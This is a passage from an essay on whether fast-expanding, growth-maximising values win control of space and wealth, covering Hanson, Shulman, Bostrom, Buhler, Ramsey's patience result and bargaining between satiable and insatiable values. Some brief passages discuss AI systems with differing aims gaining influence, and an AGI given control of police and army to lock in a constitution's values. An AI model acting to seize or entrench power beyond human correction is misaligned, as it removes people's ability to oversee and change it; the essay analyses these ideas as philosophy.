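The disagreement with Hanson therefore depends largely on how far a seed can travel without stopping. If it must stop every hundred light years, each generation uses up the best resources along the way. If it can cross to another galaxy, it bypasses most of them. Sandberg notes that where dust is dangerous, the number of probes needed rises exponentially with distance. Losses are modest up to a certain distance, then quickly become too high to sustain. Nobody can calculate that distance without knowing how such probes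 would be built.

Sandberg thinks rules still matter even when expansion takes few resources. Groups that lose contact can no longer coordinate, so starting without good ground rules could lead to great waste later. He cites an argument that civilizations could do 10³⁰ times more with the same energy by waiting until the universe is colder instead of using it early.

### Burnt stars and other people's stars

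A community can lose resources in a race either because the racers burn them, so that nobody has them, or because people with other values win them.

In a model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock, the amount wasted and the division of resources can vary separately. Suppose two groups compete for 100 units of resources, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. If each chooses its best response to the other, both spend 25 and both win 50. Together they waste half the value of the prize, but each gets the same share as if they had split it peacefully. With ten equal groups, the total wasted rises to 90. If there are only two groups and one doesn't compete, the other can take all 100 units by spending almost nothing, so little is wasted but one set of values ends up with everything.

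Hanson's title refers to the first loss, while the growth objection is mainly about the second. Expansionists have good reason to prevent waste, since in Tullock's model both groups would be better off if they agreed to take 50 units each without a race. They have much less reason to leave stars for a community that wouldn't have competed for them. Any agreement would also need a rule for dividing the stars. Martinez and Johnson (2026) observe in *Is space a Global Common?* that countries are becoming less willing to accept that space is a commons.

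### Does the fastest settler always win?

Some astronomers have expected selection to work in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that only civilizations that gave up continuous material growth would survive, so the galaxy would fill with stable and highly ethical ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their weapons before colonizing much. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) recounts a more recent proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that civilizations may collapse if they expand too quickly.

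Collapse would stop the fastest settlers only if it came before they spread. In Hanson's model, a colony can ruin its oasis after launching its seeds without slowing its descendants. A civilization that destroyed itself before its first launch would settle no other stars, but once settlers had spread to many stars, a disaster at one would leave the rest unharmed.

Settlers might also leave gaps. Geoffrey Landis suggested that large regions may stay empty if settlers can travel only a limited distance and some colonies decide not to expand further. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which settlements don't last forever and inhabited worlds form clusters with unvisited regions between them. Slower communities could settle these gaps later, if they could reach them.

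Chance matters at a frontier too. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (2026) describes experiments by Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues in which microbes spreading into empty territory separated into sectors of a single variety each, even when the varieties grew equally fast. The few individuals at the front have most of the descendants in the territory ahead, so whichever variety happens to be there can fill a whole region. Similarly, one religion might spread across a thousand stars because some of its members were on the first ship. Its success wouldn't show that its values were especially expansionist.

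Two recent models of expansion leave out the competition between values that Hanson's argument depends on. *The Interplanetary Habitable Zone* (2026) simulates self-copying machines that spread through a planetary system, but they all have the same goals and don't compete. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) assumes a single expansion speed, though it notes that an earlier model by Olson allows for competing strategies.

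### A race that ends near home

The contest might be decided before anyone leaves for another star. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever dominates the solar system could stop others from leaving it. The likeliest way to dominate it is with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The collectors would power asteroid mining to make more collectors, so a small head start could grow into a large lead. In the post's example, the leader has about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years.

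The post's author guesses that events on Earth have about a 70% chance of determining humanity's long-term course and the contest for the solar system about 30%, which leaves almost no chance that the race between the stars will decide it. Commenters question several steps, including whether anyone could build such a swarm in secret. If one group did gain control, it would be a singleton. It would not need to use up resources in a race, and other communities could settle the stars only on its terms.

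If several groups reach the stars, the first division of stars among them may last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle hold them indefinitely. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that a defender would need only about a fifth as much energy as an attacker. This advantage would protect a small, slow-growing community from its neighbours if it had claimed a star in time. A community that arrived after the stars were claimed would have to buy one or be given one.

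## Can communities that care about other things keep pace with those that only expand?

A community that wants to claim stars must build probes with resources it could have used for its members' lives. Some of its rivals may want only to expand, so they can use all their resources for probes. Bostrom argues that such rivals would win if nothing restrained them. Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that communities with other aims could expand almost as fast if they were willing to wait for what they wanted.

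### Bostrom's pessimistic case

Bostrom's essay argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution has led to better things so far and will go on doing so. He describes two scenarios in which life becomes ever more complex while everything people value disappears. He doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

In one scenario, uploads outsource parts of their own minds. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted. In the end, the economy might be immensely rich but consist of modules that trade with one another without forming any conscious mind that could enjoy the wealth.

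Bostrom concedes that human-sized minds might be the most efficient arrangement, since an arithmetic module may work only with a language module made to fit it. But human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, and software has different limits.

In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, most of it dull and repetitive. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because the tendencies behind them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but those tendencies may not help in an economy of copied minds.

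Bostrom doubts that much play and art would survive as signals. Only a fit peacock can sustain its tail, and wit and generosity likewise show qualities that are hard to fake. But many such displays exist to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also get better evidence with fewer resources, much as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive suits. And some displays aren't worth saving, such as the feasts at which Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth.

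The eudaemonic agents, who still do things for their own sake, are therefore at a disadvantage in both scenarios. Bostrom extends this to space in a footnote, arguing that eudaemonic agents might claim some new territory but would eventually run out of opportunities because their more efficient competitors would have got there first. Shulman disputes this last step.

### Expand first, live well later

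Shulman imagines two civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argues that the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start making happy lives.

The only extra thing their probes would need to carry, compared with the Locusts' probes, is instructions for what to do afterwards. Any probe that can build more probes must carry an AI system, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions would increase this data by perhaps one part in a billion. Data would make up only a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. The instructions could be even shorter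 if they only told the probe to obey orders that arrive later.

The following figures show how much ground various speed penalties would cost over 10 billion light years.

| Speed penalty | Distance lost |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light years |
| One part in a billion | 10 light years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light years |
| 0.07% | 7 million light years |

The first row is Shulman's estimate, which amounts to arriving less than four days late after a journey of 10 billion years. Collisions with dust or uneven distances between stars would matter far more. The last row uses the penalty from the earlier example of Hanson's model, in which a colony left 1% of its resources with people who stayed behind. Seven million light years is more than twice the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Shulman's reply therefore works much better for settlers who put off living well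 than for those who start along the way.

If civilizations could expand without limit, even the smallest penalty would eventually be decisive. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light years apart. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would gain those 10 light years after travelling 10 trillion. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. Shulman puts the limit at a few billion light years, so the race would end long before the Locusts gained 10 light years.

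The finite universe also limits waste. Early in the race, burning a whole solar system to go slightly faster may be worthwhile because many galaxies are still unclaimed, and the Eudaimonians would have to do it too to keep pace. Near the end, little is left to win, so they can stop burning resources and use the last stars they reach for what they care about. If the two sides split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the Eudaimonians would get half of what they could have had alone.

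Hanson answered in the comments that the strategy could work for settlers who started with a large share of the frontier, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". They would have to compete as hard as everyone else and use a star for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to help them compete. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

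Another commenter objected that if stars are hard to defend, patience won't help the Eudaimonians, because they would have to keep spending everything on weapons and could never turn to welfare. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make defence manageable. The difficulty is harder to dismiss in Bostrom's scenarios, which take place in a crowded economy. The race for galaxies ends when there are none left to claim, but competition for work and customers may never reach a point where the winners can relax.

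### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano (2019) presents a more general form of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which considers a world that people share with AI systems whose aims differ from theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". This term covers forms of influence, such as money, land or knowledge, that their owner can later use for any purpose.

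Applied to communities, the assumption implies that one with 10% of the world's resources could keep about 10%, whatever its values, by investing as shrewdly as its most ambitious rival. Shulman's Eudaimonians do this with probes. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and doesn't claim that it is true. Wei Dai suggests in the comments that treating it as a goal to work towards would be better.

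Christiano accepts that someone who cares less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but considers this a one-time loss. Wei Dai objects that a one-time loss could still cost much of the universe's potential value. A recurring loss would eventually be much larger. Suppose two communities each have 100 units of wealth. If one spends 50 on its members' pleasure and then invests exactly as the other does, it will hold a third of their combined wealth from then on. If it instead spends 1% of its wealth every year while the other reinvests everything, its wealth relative to the other's will halve about every 69 years. After 1,000 years, the other community will be more than 20,000 times as rich.

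Spending a fixed amount each year has an effect more like that of a single loss. If both communities start with 100 units of wealth earning 3% a year, and the first spends one unit annually, it falls behind until it has two thirds as much as the other, and no further. A community can therefore spend on other things while it expands and still keep pace, as long as its spending doesn't rise in step with its wealth.

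Wei Dai also doubts that people would always understand a cleverer rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano worries that people might hand their resources to an AI system that only seemed like a good idea at the time. Both problems could affect communities that differ in skill, even if their values were equally suited to growth.

### Selection within and between civilizations

Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that values that lead to more expansion should be more common among whoever ends up with the most resources. In Buhler's example, agents who value spreading for its own sake will probably colonize more than agents who hate causing "space pollution". He considers the thesis almost trivially true, but he is very uncertain how strong the effect is.

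Selection could operate among groups within a civilization or between whole civilizations. The growth objection concerns selection within a civilization, since communities under common rules belong to the same one. Shulman's story is about two separate civilizations. Buhler thinks there is much more scope for selection within a civilization than between civilizations, unless something fixes the civilization's values early.

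He gives two reasons why it might be stronger than people expect. One is that advanced AI could speed it up. The other is that people today may live in what Hanson calls the dream time, an unusually comfortable period in which they can value almost anything and still get by, while their descendants may not be able to.

Shulman replies that agents with many different goals have the same reason to claim resources first and pursue their goals later, so they may behave much the same while competing for resources. Buhler treats this as the best reason to expect only weak selection, though he thinks it can be challenged.

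Several readers also doubt that the effect is strong. One guesses that selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because selection requires many different agents competing for a long time. The same reader notes that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more grasping than average, but not drastically. Buhler answers that the race for space hasn't begun, so nobody should expect to see its effects yet. Another reader points out that if probes can easily get close to the speed of light, mildly expansionist civilizations will spread about as fast as extreme ones.

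The physicist David Deutsch argues that a society can keep gaining knowledge only if it values tolerance, truth and criticism, because otherwise its errors accumulate. If he is right, a community devoted to growth alone might fall behind more open-minded rivals. But open-mindedness would be an advantage only while there was still something useful to discover, and Hanson's model of the frontier begins after technology has stopped improving.

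### Can anyone guarantee that values will last?

The Eudaimonians need to keep wanting happy lives through billions of years of behaving like Locusts. Shulman points out that digital minds can compare spare copies of their data and correct any errors, so their values needn't mutate as genes do. Bostrom agrees that advanced beings could reduce copying errors to almost nothing. He worries more that minds will change as they learn, add new abilities and influence one another, in ways that may be impossible to predict. Preventing all such changes might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

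Bostrom also notes that prevention would come too late if some of the original population already cared only about competing. For individuals, he suggests "safety pacts", in which an upload appoints a trusted copy of itself to reverse any change to its mind that it would not have approved beforehand.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman studied a larger version of this problem in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say global value lock-in happens when powerful actors go from having many possible future values to having only a few, with very little chance that any of those actors will later adopt other values.

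Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how a dominant government could bring this about. The government would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. It would periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of the American founders what they meant, instead of leaving judges to interpret the text.

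The same method could help a patient community keep its commitments. Its probes could carry the original instructions and check each new colony against them. Bostrom proposes something similar for a singleton, whose settlers would have a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and would have to pass that desire on. The checks could let a colony keep learning as long as its purpose survives. However, no one has built a mind that can pass such checks for even a century.

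Lock-in would also stop selection within a civilization, but it would favour whoever was ahead at the time. After centuries of expansion, it would preserve the expansionists' gains. A slow-growing community would benefit if lock-in came early, while the community still had a large share, and if those in charge chose to include its values.

Forethought describes how individuals could have a similar effect. People who never died could keep their power indefinitely. Parents or rulers could design the next generation to share their values. A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. Designed values are a particular problem for free association, because the right to leave means little to someone who was designed never to want to leave. Forethought also warns that a society that designs its children may lose a source of moral progress, since new generations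 have often dropped their elders' mistakes.

### Values that cannot wait

Shulman's reply works for values about how people eventually use resources, provided that their holders don't mind what happens in the meantime. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can wait, as can someone who wants to build cathedrals or prove theorems. They lose the resources used up in the race to expand, but keep roughly their original share of what remains.

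A community that wants to live slowly now can't easily put that off until after it has expanded. The Amish could hardly postpone a life without modern technology until they had used it to settle a galaxy, because they value the way of life itself and the people who want it are alive today. Very long lives would make waiting easier for some people, but not for those who object to using the technology. A community can also send machines to compete while its members go on as before, but then it has to keep its spending at home from growing with its wealth.

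Communities that insist on deciding slowly face a further problem, because a delay at the start can cost more than a slower probe. Suppose two civilizations 10 light years apart send out probes at almost the speed of light. If they launch together, each is first to half of the distant galaxies. If one launches d years later, its share falls to

(1 − d/10)/2

A five-year delay leaves the slower community with 25% of the territory, and a ten-year delay leaves it with nothing, because by then its rival's probes have reached its own star. If two communities share a planet and their probes are equally fast, the one that delays arrives second everywhere. Over very long distances, though, random differences in speed could outweigh a delay of a few years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that delaying widespread settlement of space might be wise, which would give cautious communities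 time to think if everyone else waited too.

Valuing **untouched nature** can lead a community to expand or hold it back. A person who wants as many stars as possible to remain wild has a reason to expand, since a community that owns a star can decide to leave it alone. If Sandberg is right that expansion takes only a tiny part of the resources it reaches, such a community could preserve nearly everything it claimed. But a person who believes it is wrong to interfere with any star can't send probes that take one apart for materials, and anyone else can claim the stars this person leaves alone.

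Buhler argues that selection works against aversion to suffering, because those who want to avoid causing suffering must bear the burden of caution and others need not. Here too, only some of the caution can wait. Expansion could lead to wars with other civilizations, and it might rely on simulations or software processes that can suffer. An accident or an attack could also corrupt a project meant to create happy minds so that it creates miserable ones. A civilization has to guard against these dangers before they occur, and each precaution may slow it down.

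Buhler considers two groups that both favour expansion, one of which insists on doing it safely. If they compete separately, he expects the reckless group to win, other things being equal. If the cautious group joins the reckless project to make it safer, he expects their colleagues to gradually push out those who insist most on caution. This may be too pessimistic, since accidents also slow expansion and some precautions prevent more delay than they cause. How much caution slows a group down also depends on how many routes there are to advanced technology. A reader of Buhler's post compares reaching that technology to climbing a mountain. If many paths lead to the summit, a civilization can avoid those that involve suffering, but if there is only one, its values may keep it from reaching the top.

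Whether someone who hates suffering can wait therefore depends on what they want. If they want to minimize total suffering, they may accept some risk of causing it to claim stars that crueller settlers would otherwise take. If they refuse to take any risk of causing suffering themselves, they can't use Shulman's strategy, because it begins with steps they reject.

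## What happens when some values are satisfied with little and others want without limit?

A community that grows slowly may not need much. If its members want a valley, a temple and time with one another, they lose nothing they care about when their neighbours claim a billion stars. But a community that wants as many happy lives as possible loses something whenever somebody else takes a star, because that star could have supported more of them.

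The first community's values are resource-satiable, meaning a modest amount of resources meets them almost fully. The second community's values are resource-insatiable, meaning more resources always bring substantially more of what it wants.

### Two curves

Economists show the difference with utility curves, which plot how satisfied people are against how much they have. The curve for a satiable value rises steeply and then levels off. The simplest curve for an insatiable value is a straight line, where twice the resources are twice as good.

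A simple formula for a curve that levels off is

satisfaction = x/(x + h)

where x is the community's share of all resources and h is the share that would satisfy it halfway. The table sets h at 0.01% and compares this value with a linear one.

| Share of resources | Satiable value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50% satisfied | 0.01% satisfied |
| 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 50% |

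The satiable community gains almost nothing when its share of resources rises from 1% to 50%, while the linear one gains 49 points. In practice, people need a certain amount of resources rather than a share of the total, so h shrinks as the total grows.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) use the idea of satiable values to ask what governments should aim for if AI greatly surpassed human intelligence and made the world vastly richer. In an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, 5% of output could give everyone alive $40,000 a year. Whether an extremely rich state gave away 0.1% or 10% of its output would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all.

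Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor country, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough country, even this slight concern is enough for the planner to restrict it, whereas a planner with no concern for animals never would. They conclude that the priority in a very rich world is to have at least some generosity. They call a small but reliable minimum of it "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for tiny quantities.

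But they say this holds only if these values have at least a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with more popular values only for resources.

### Insatiable does not mean selfish

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, value grows linearly with resources, since twice as many stars could support twice as many happy lives. A total utilitarian might live in a small flat and still want every star for other people's benefit.

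Selfish wants often level off, but they don't have to. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them. Rivalry can also make a want insatiable. If two people each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, no amount can satisfy both.

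A community that keeps growing can want resources without limit even if each member is satisfied with little. An Amish family may need only a farm, but if the roughly 100,000 Amish households kept doubling every 20 years, there would be about 10²⁰ of them after 1,000 years. That is about as many as the highest estimate Bostrom and colleagues cite for the number of stars within reach.

People may also become harder to satisfy as they get richer, because they meet their satiable wants first. Suppose a woman prefers to spend her first $1 million each year on herself and give the rest to a cause. With an income of $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this reasoning but doubt that the extra money would mostly go to good causes. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

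### Spending and saving

Insatiable values give their holders a reason to keep saving after others have enough. Suppose two communities both earn 5% a year on their wealth. One lives on its members' wages and saves all its returns, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. The other spends three-fifths of its returns, so its wealth grows by 2%. If the saver starts with 1% of all wealth, then by the share formula from earlier it holds half after about 153 years and 99% after about 306.

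By the time the saver owns half of everything, the spender is 21 times as rich as when it started. If the spender's wealth has grown faster than its population, and its values can be satisfied with limited resources, it may have no complaint. But a community that wanted to fill the universe with poetry, and spent its returns on poets from the start, would have lost most of what it could eventually have had.

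Wanting without limit doesn't guarantee saving, though. A community that always wants more feasts right away will save nothing, while a contented village that fears bad harvests may save a great deal. Selection through wealth favours patience directly, and it favours insatiable values only to the extent that they make people patient.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see some hope in this, because people who care about future generations have more reason to save than those who care mainly about their own comfort. But the same patience can serve a selfish aim or a mistaken ideology. Patient savers may also have too little time to gain much influence if people soon make the decisions that settle the long-term future.

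### The most patient household

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient people would end up owning everything, even if returns fall as people accumulate capital.

Suppose a patient community will keep its wealth for any return of at least 3%, while a less patient one wants at least 5%. When capital is scarce and earns 8%, both save, which pushes the return down. Once it drops below 5%, the less patient community starts to spend its capital, while the patient one keeps accumulating until the return reaches 3%. By then the patient community owns all the capital and the other lives on wages.

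Hayashi (2020) notes that the result doesn't depend on what people earn or how much capital they start with. He credits Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), among others, with confirming it for models that divide time into separate periods. Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove it for continuous time in *On Ramseyʼs conjecture*. In their model, households can't borrow, and the most patient one owns all the capital after a finite time.

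Other assumptions can produce less extreme outcomes. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), patience varies, people take account of one another's saving, and everyone keeps some capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a steady flow of newcomers who start with nothing, and find that less patient people can also remain owners. Ramsey's conclusion that wealth shifts toward the most patient people seems more reliable than his conclusion that they end up with all the capital.

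*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, extended this kind of reasoning to risky investments by asking which investors gain wealth if all save at the same rate. The winners invest as if to maximize the average growth rate of their wealth, a strategy gamblers call the Kelly rule. In a repeated bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, someone who stakes 20% of her wealth each time will see it grow by about 2% a round in the long run. Someone who stakes 60% will lose about 8% a round, even though each bet is in his favour.

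In later work (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save. If investors can insure against every risk and the economy doesn't grow without limit, survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. A patient group with false beliefs may therefore lose to a less patient one with more accurate beliefs. Survival in these models doesn't depend on what the wealth is for, so a monastery and an arms dealer with the same patience and beliefs would do equally well.

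### When machines do all the work

In Ramsey's model, impatient people still have their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what happens if AI and robots can replace all human labour. They argue that, until now, inequality from saving has largely corrected itself. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated tools, the return on tools fell and wages rose. This correction disappears if robots can use the hammers.

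People who save more would then pull ever further ahead, and a family that spent its fortune could hardly earn it back. Trammell and Patel add that the rich get better returns, partly because they can invest in private companies closed to small savers. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently.

Trammell and Patel reject Kaufmann's forecast that groups with high birth rates will inherit the earth. They expect it to go instead to those who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can bind their heirs to do the same. Charitable trusts that spend slowly could also gain a growing share, so the winners need not be selfish. If governments capped inequality, however, they think high birth rates could prevail.

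Their critics mainly dispute the assumptions. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus the reward savers demand for waiting. Fast progress makes equipment obsolete, so he thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly depreciate by 30% a year. If savers also want 3%, new capital must earn more than 33% a year forever. Otherwise accumulation stops at a high but finite level, and workers keep part of the income.

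Albrecht's point is about how income is split between capital and labour, and it gives little reason to think impatient owners would keep their capital. Ramsey's process ends at the sort of finite level that Albrecht expects, with the most patient people owning the capital. Those who own none would be much better off, though, if they still earned wages.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises implausible. He doubts that humans would remain the main owners of capital. If AI systems could own property, those instructed to seek the highest returns would presumably end up with most of it. He also doubts that anyone would respect property rights indefinitely once the property included whole galaxies.

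### A bargain over the stars

If one community needs little and another wants as much as possible, both could get nearly everything they want. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other reachable galaxy. The Milky Way has at most about 400 billion stars, while the lowest estimate for the reachable universe is 10¹⁸ stars, so the utilitarians would give up less than one star in a million.

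Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter summary of the essay, describes a deal in which environmentalists keep only the Earth. Zvi would seemingly be glad to accept a similar deal, in which he gets a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing while others own galaxies.

A satiable community that already held half the universe would gain little from selling most of it for more resources, but it might want other things in exchange. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups can differ in which places they value, how soon they want things and how much risk they accept. For example, a community might trade a distant galaxy for peace and quiet near home.

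Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, emphasizes the gain from avoiding a contest. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an even chance of winning complete control, each gets 50% of what it wants on average. If they instead agree to remove the 60% of suffering wild animals that the ecologists care about least, while keeping some of every species, each side might be guaranteed 60%.

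The terms of a deal depend on each side's power, as Tomasik admits. Suppose the satiable community in the table has a 1% chance of winning a contest for all resources against a rival with linear values. The community gains from any deal that gives it more than about 0.0001% of resources, and the rival gains from any deal that leaves it more than 99%. If they agree that the community gets 0.1%, the community is 91% satisfied and the rival is 99.9% satisfied.

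If the community waits until its chance is one in 10,000, the rival has no reason to offer more than 0.01%, which satisfies the community only halfway. Tomasik compares bargaining to selling a young company, whose founders may hold out if they expect it to grow. By the same logic, a community that expects its share to shrink should settle early. But if it never intended to compete for the stars, its rival has nothing to fear from it and may not offer it a share.

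Some people would refuse to bargain even on good terms. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half the universe's matter would give this person only a quarter of the value of the whole, so they would prefer an even chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks such values are rare. A more familiar difficulty is that offering people money for something they hold sacred may make them less willing to compromise, though they may exchange it for something else they hold sacred.

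### Threats

Unlike trade, threats don't leave both sides better off. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Bob would be better off if Alice didn't exist, whether or not he gives in.

Communities with satiable values may be especially vulnerable to threats, because the good they can gain is limited but the harm they can suffer is not. Suppose a community can gain at most 100 points, but loses 50 for every 0.01% of resources that somebody spends on harming what it loves. If a rival spent 0.1% of resources on carrying out a threat, the community would lose 500 points, far more than its secure share could ever provide.

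Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, and that other writers avoid the subject because discussing threats might encourage them. They think threats matter a great deal, because most of the moral views they consider do badly if people carry out threats, even using only a small share of all resources. They are also unsure whether groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A framework that bans only force might not cover Alice's threat, particularly if she owns the animals.

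### Two values without limit

A bargain is also harder if both sides want everything. If two communities have linear values and equal power, an even split gives each 50% of what it wants, the same as it would get on average from an even gamble for everything. They can do better only by finding uses of resources that serve both.

If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. Suppose the groups have equal resources. If each used its half for its own ideal, it would get 50% of what it could get with all the resources. If the hybrid beings were 70% as good by each group's standards as its ideal, both would get 70% by pooling everything. If the beings were only 40% as good, both groups would do better by keeping their resources separate. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect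 the second case to be more common, because the best way to serve each value is probably very specific.

Values that look alike can be the hardest to combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie can make a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob. Two expansionist churches may therefore have less to offer each other than either could offer a community that wants a nature reserve.

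These conflicts could become more common as people grow richer and satisfy the wants that have a limit. The timing of a bargain also matters in a second way. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that many people would settle today for goods whose value levels off, such as comfort and security, but would ask for much more once they had those.

### Caring about what the neighbours do

The bargain assumes that each side cares mainly about its own share. Someone who wants the Earth's forests to survive is easy to satisfy, but someone who wants every wild planet left undisturbed is not. A person who hates cruelty may not be satisfied with a peaceful community of their own if the rest of the galaxy is full of suffering. Nozick's existential utopians, who want only to live by their own pattern, could accept a small share much more easily than his missionaries, who want everyone to join them.

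Bostrom and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that nobody directly oppose the value. That condition is hard to meet, because many religious and moral traditions condemn what other people do in private, and a large majority could ban things that a minority values above all else. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to current bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which, from a hedonist's point of view, may forbid some of the best experiences money can buy.

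Trade can still help if the two sides care to different degrees. If most people hardly care how digital minds fare, a minority who care a lot could pay the majority to treat those minds better. The minority would have to spend part of its own share on changing how its neighbours behave, so it might need much more than a valley.

### Keeping a small share

A satiable community needs its share to last. Its neighbours would gain only 1% by taking its 1%, but a neighbour with insatiable values has no reason to ignore even that small gain. The community may also be unable to defend itself, because it stopped accumulating resources once it had enough. Saving more than it needs would make it safer but also make it behave more like its insatiable neighbours.

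Zvi sees nothing inherently wrong with one person owning an apartment and another owning the Andromeda galaxy. Like Bostrom, he is more concerned that great wealth could turn into political power.

Distance makes agreements harder to check. Tomasik calculates that representatives from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even travelling as radio signals, and another 55 million to send back a decision. Settlers who had broken their promises could destroy any inspectors sent to their galaxy. He therefore suggests that people divide the universe before they send out the first probes, or send a mixture of factions to every galaxy so that each can watch the others. Both plans require settlers to keep their original aims for billions of years, and he doubts they would.

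Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful that advanced AI could make contracts impossible to break. Bostrom and colleagues describe a different protection, which depends on who holds power rather than on the community's own strength. A small share would be safe if many groups with different values all kept some influence, or if one dominant group cared even slightly about the others.

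## Are fair rules neutral if their results are lopsided?

Members of a community with a tiny share of the world's resources may be secure and content but still wonder whether the rules that led to that small share were fair. Defenders of free association can answer that the rules are neutral because they are the same for everybody and nobody wrote them to favour one way of life. Whether that answer is good enough depends on what neutrality requires.

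### Procedure, aim and effect

Rawls (2005) distinguishes three kinds of neutrality in *Political Liberalism*. A rule is neutral in procedure if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. It is neutral in aim if nobody designed it to favour any way of life. It is neutral in effect if it leaves every way of life equally likely to gain or lose adherents and resources.

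Rawls claims only that his theory is neutral in aim. It isn't neutral in procedure, because its principles rest on substantive ideas about fairness, and he gives up neutrality of effect as impracticable. Basic institutions always influence which beliefs last and win followers, and he thinks it futile to try to cancel these influences or even to measure them. An authority that wanted the Amish and their neighbours to have equal prospects would have to offset the effects of farm prices, contraception and mobile phones on each group, and then offset the side effects of its own corrections.

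Rawls gives schooling as one example. Some religious groups want to keep apart from the modern world. Rawls would still require their children to learn about their civil rights, including that leaving a religion is no crime, so that ignorance or fear doesn't keep them in the group as adults. He admits that such lessons may draw some children away, and says people may have to accept this with regret.

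Rawls borrows the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin's claim that there is no social world without loss. Values conflict, so every society leaves out some valuable ways of life. Some disappear because they are unjust, such as those that depend on slavery. Others are permissible but fail to keep their followers once people are free. He doesn't count the second kind of loss as an injustice if the way of life had a fair opportunity to maintain itself and gain followers.

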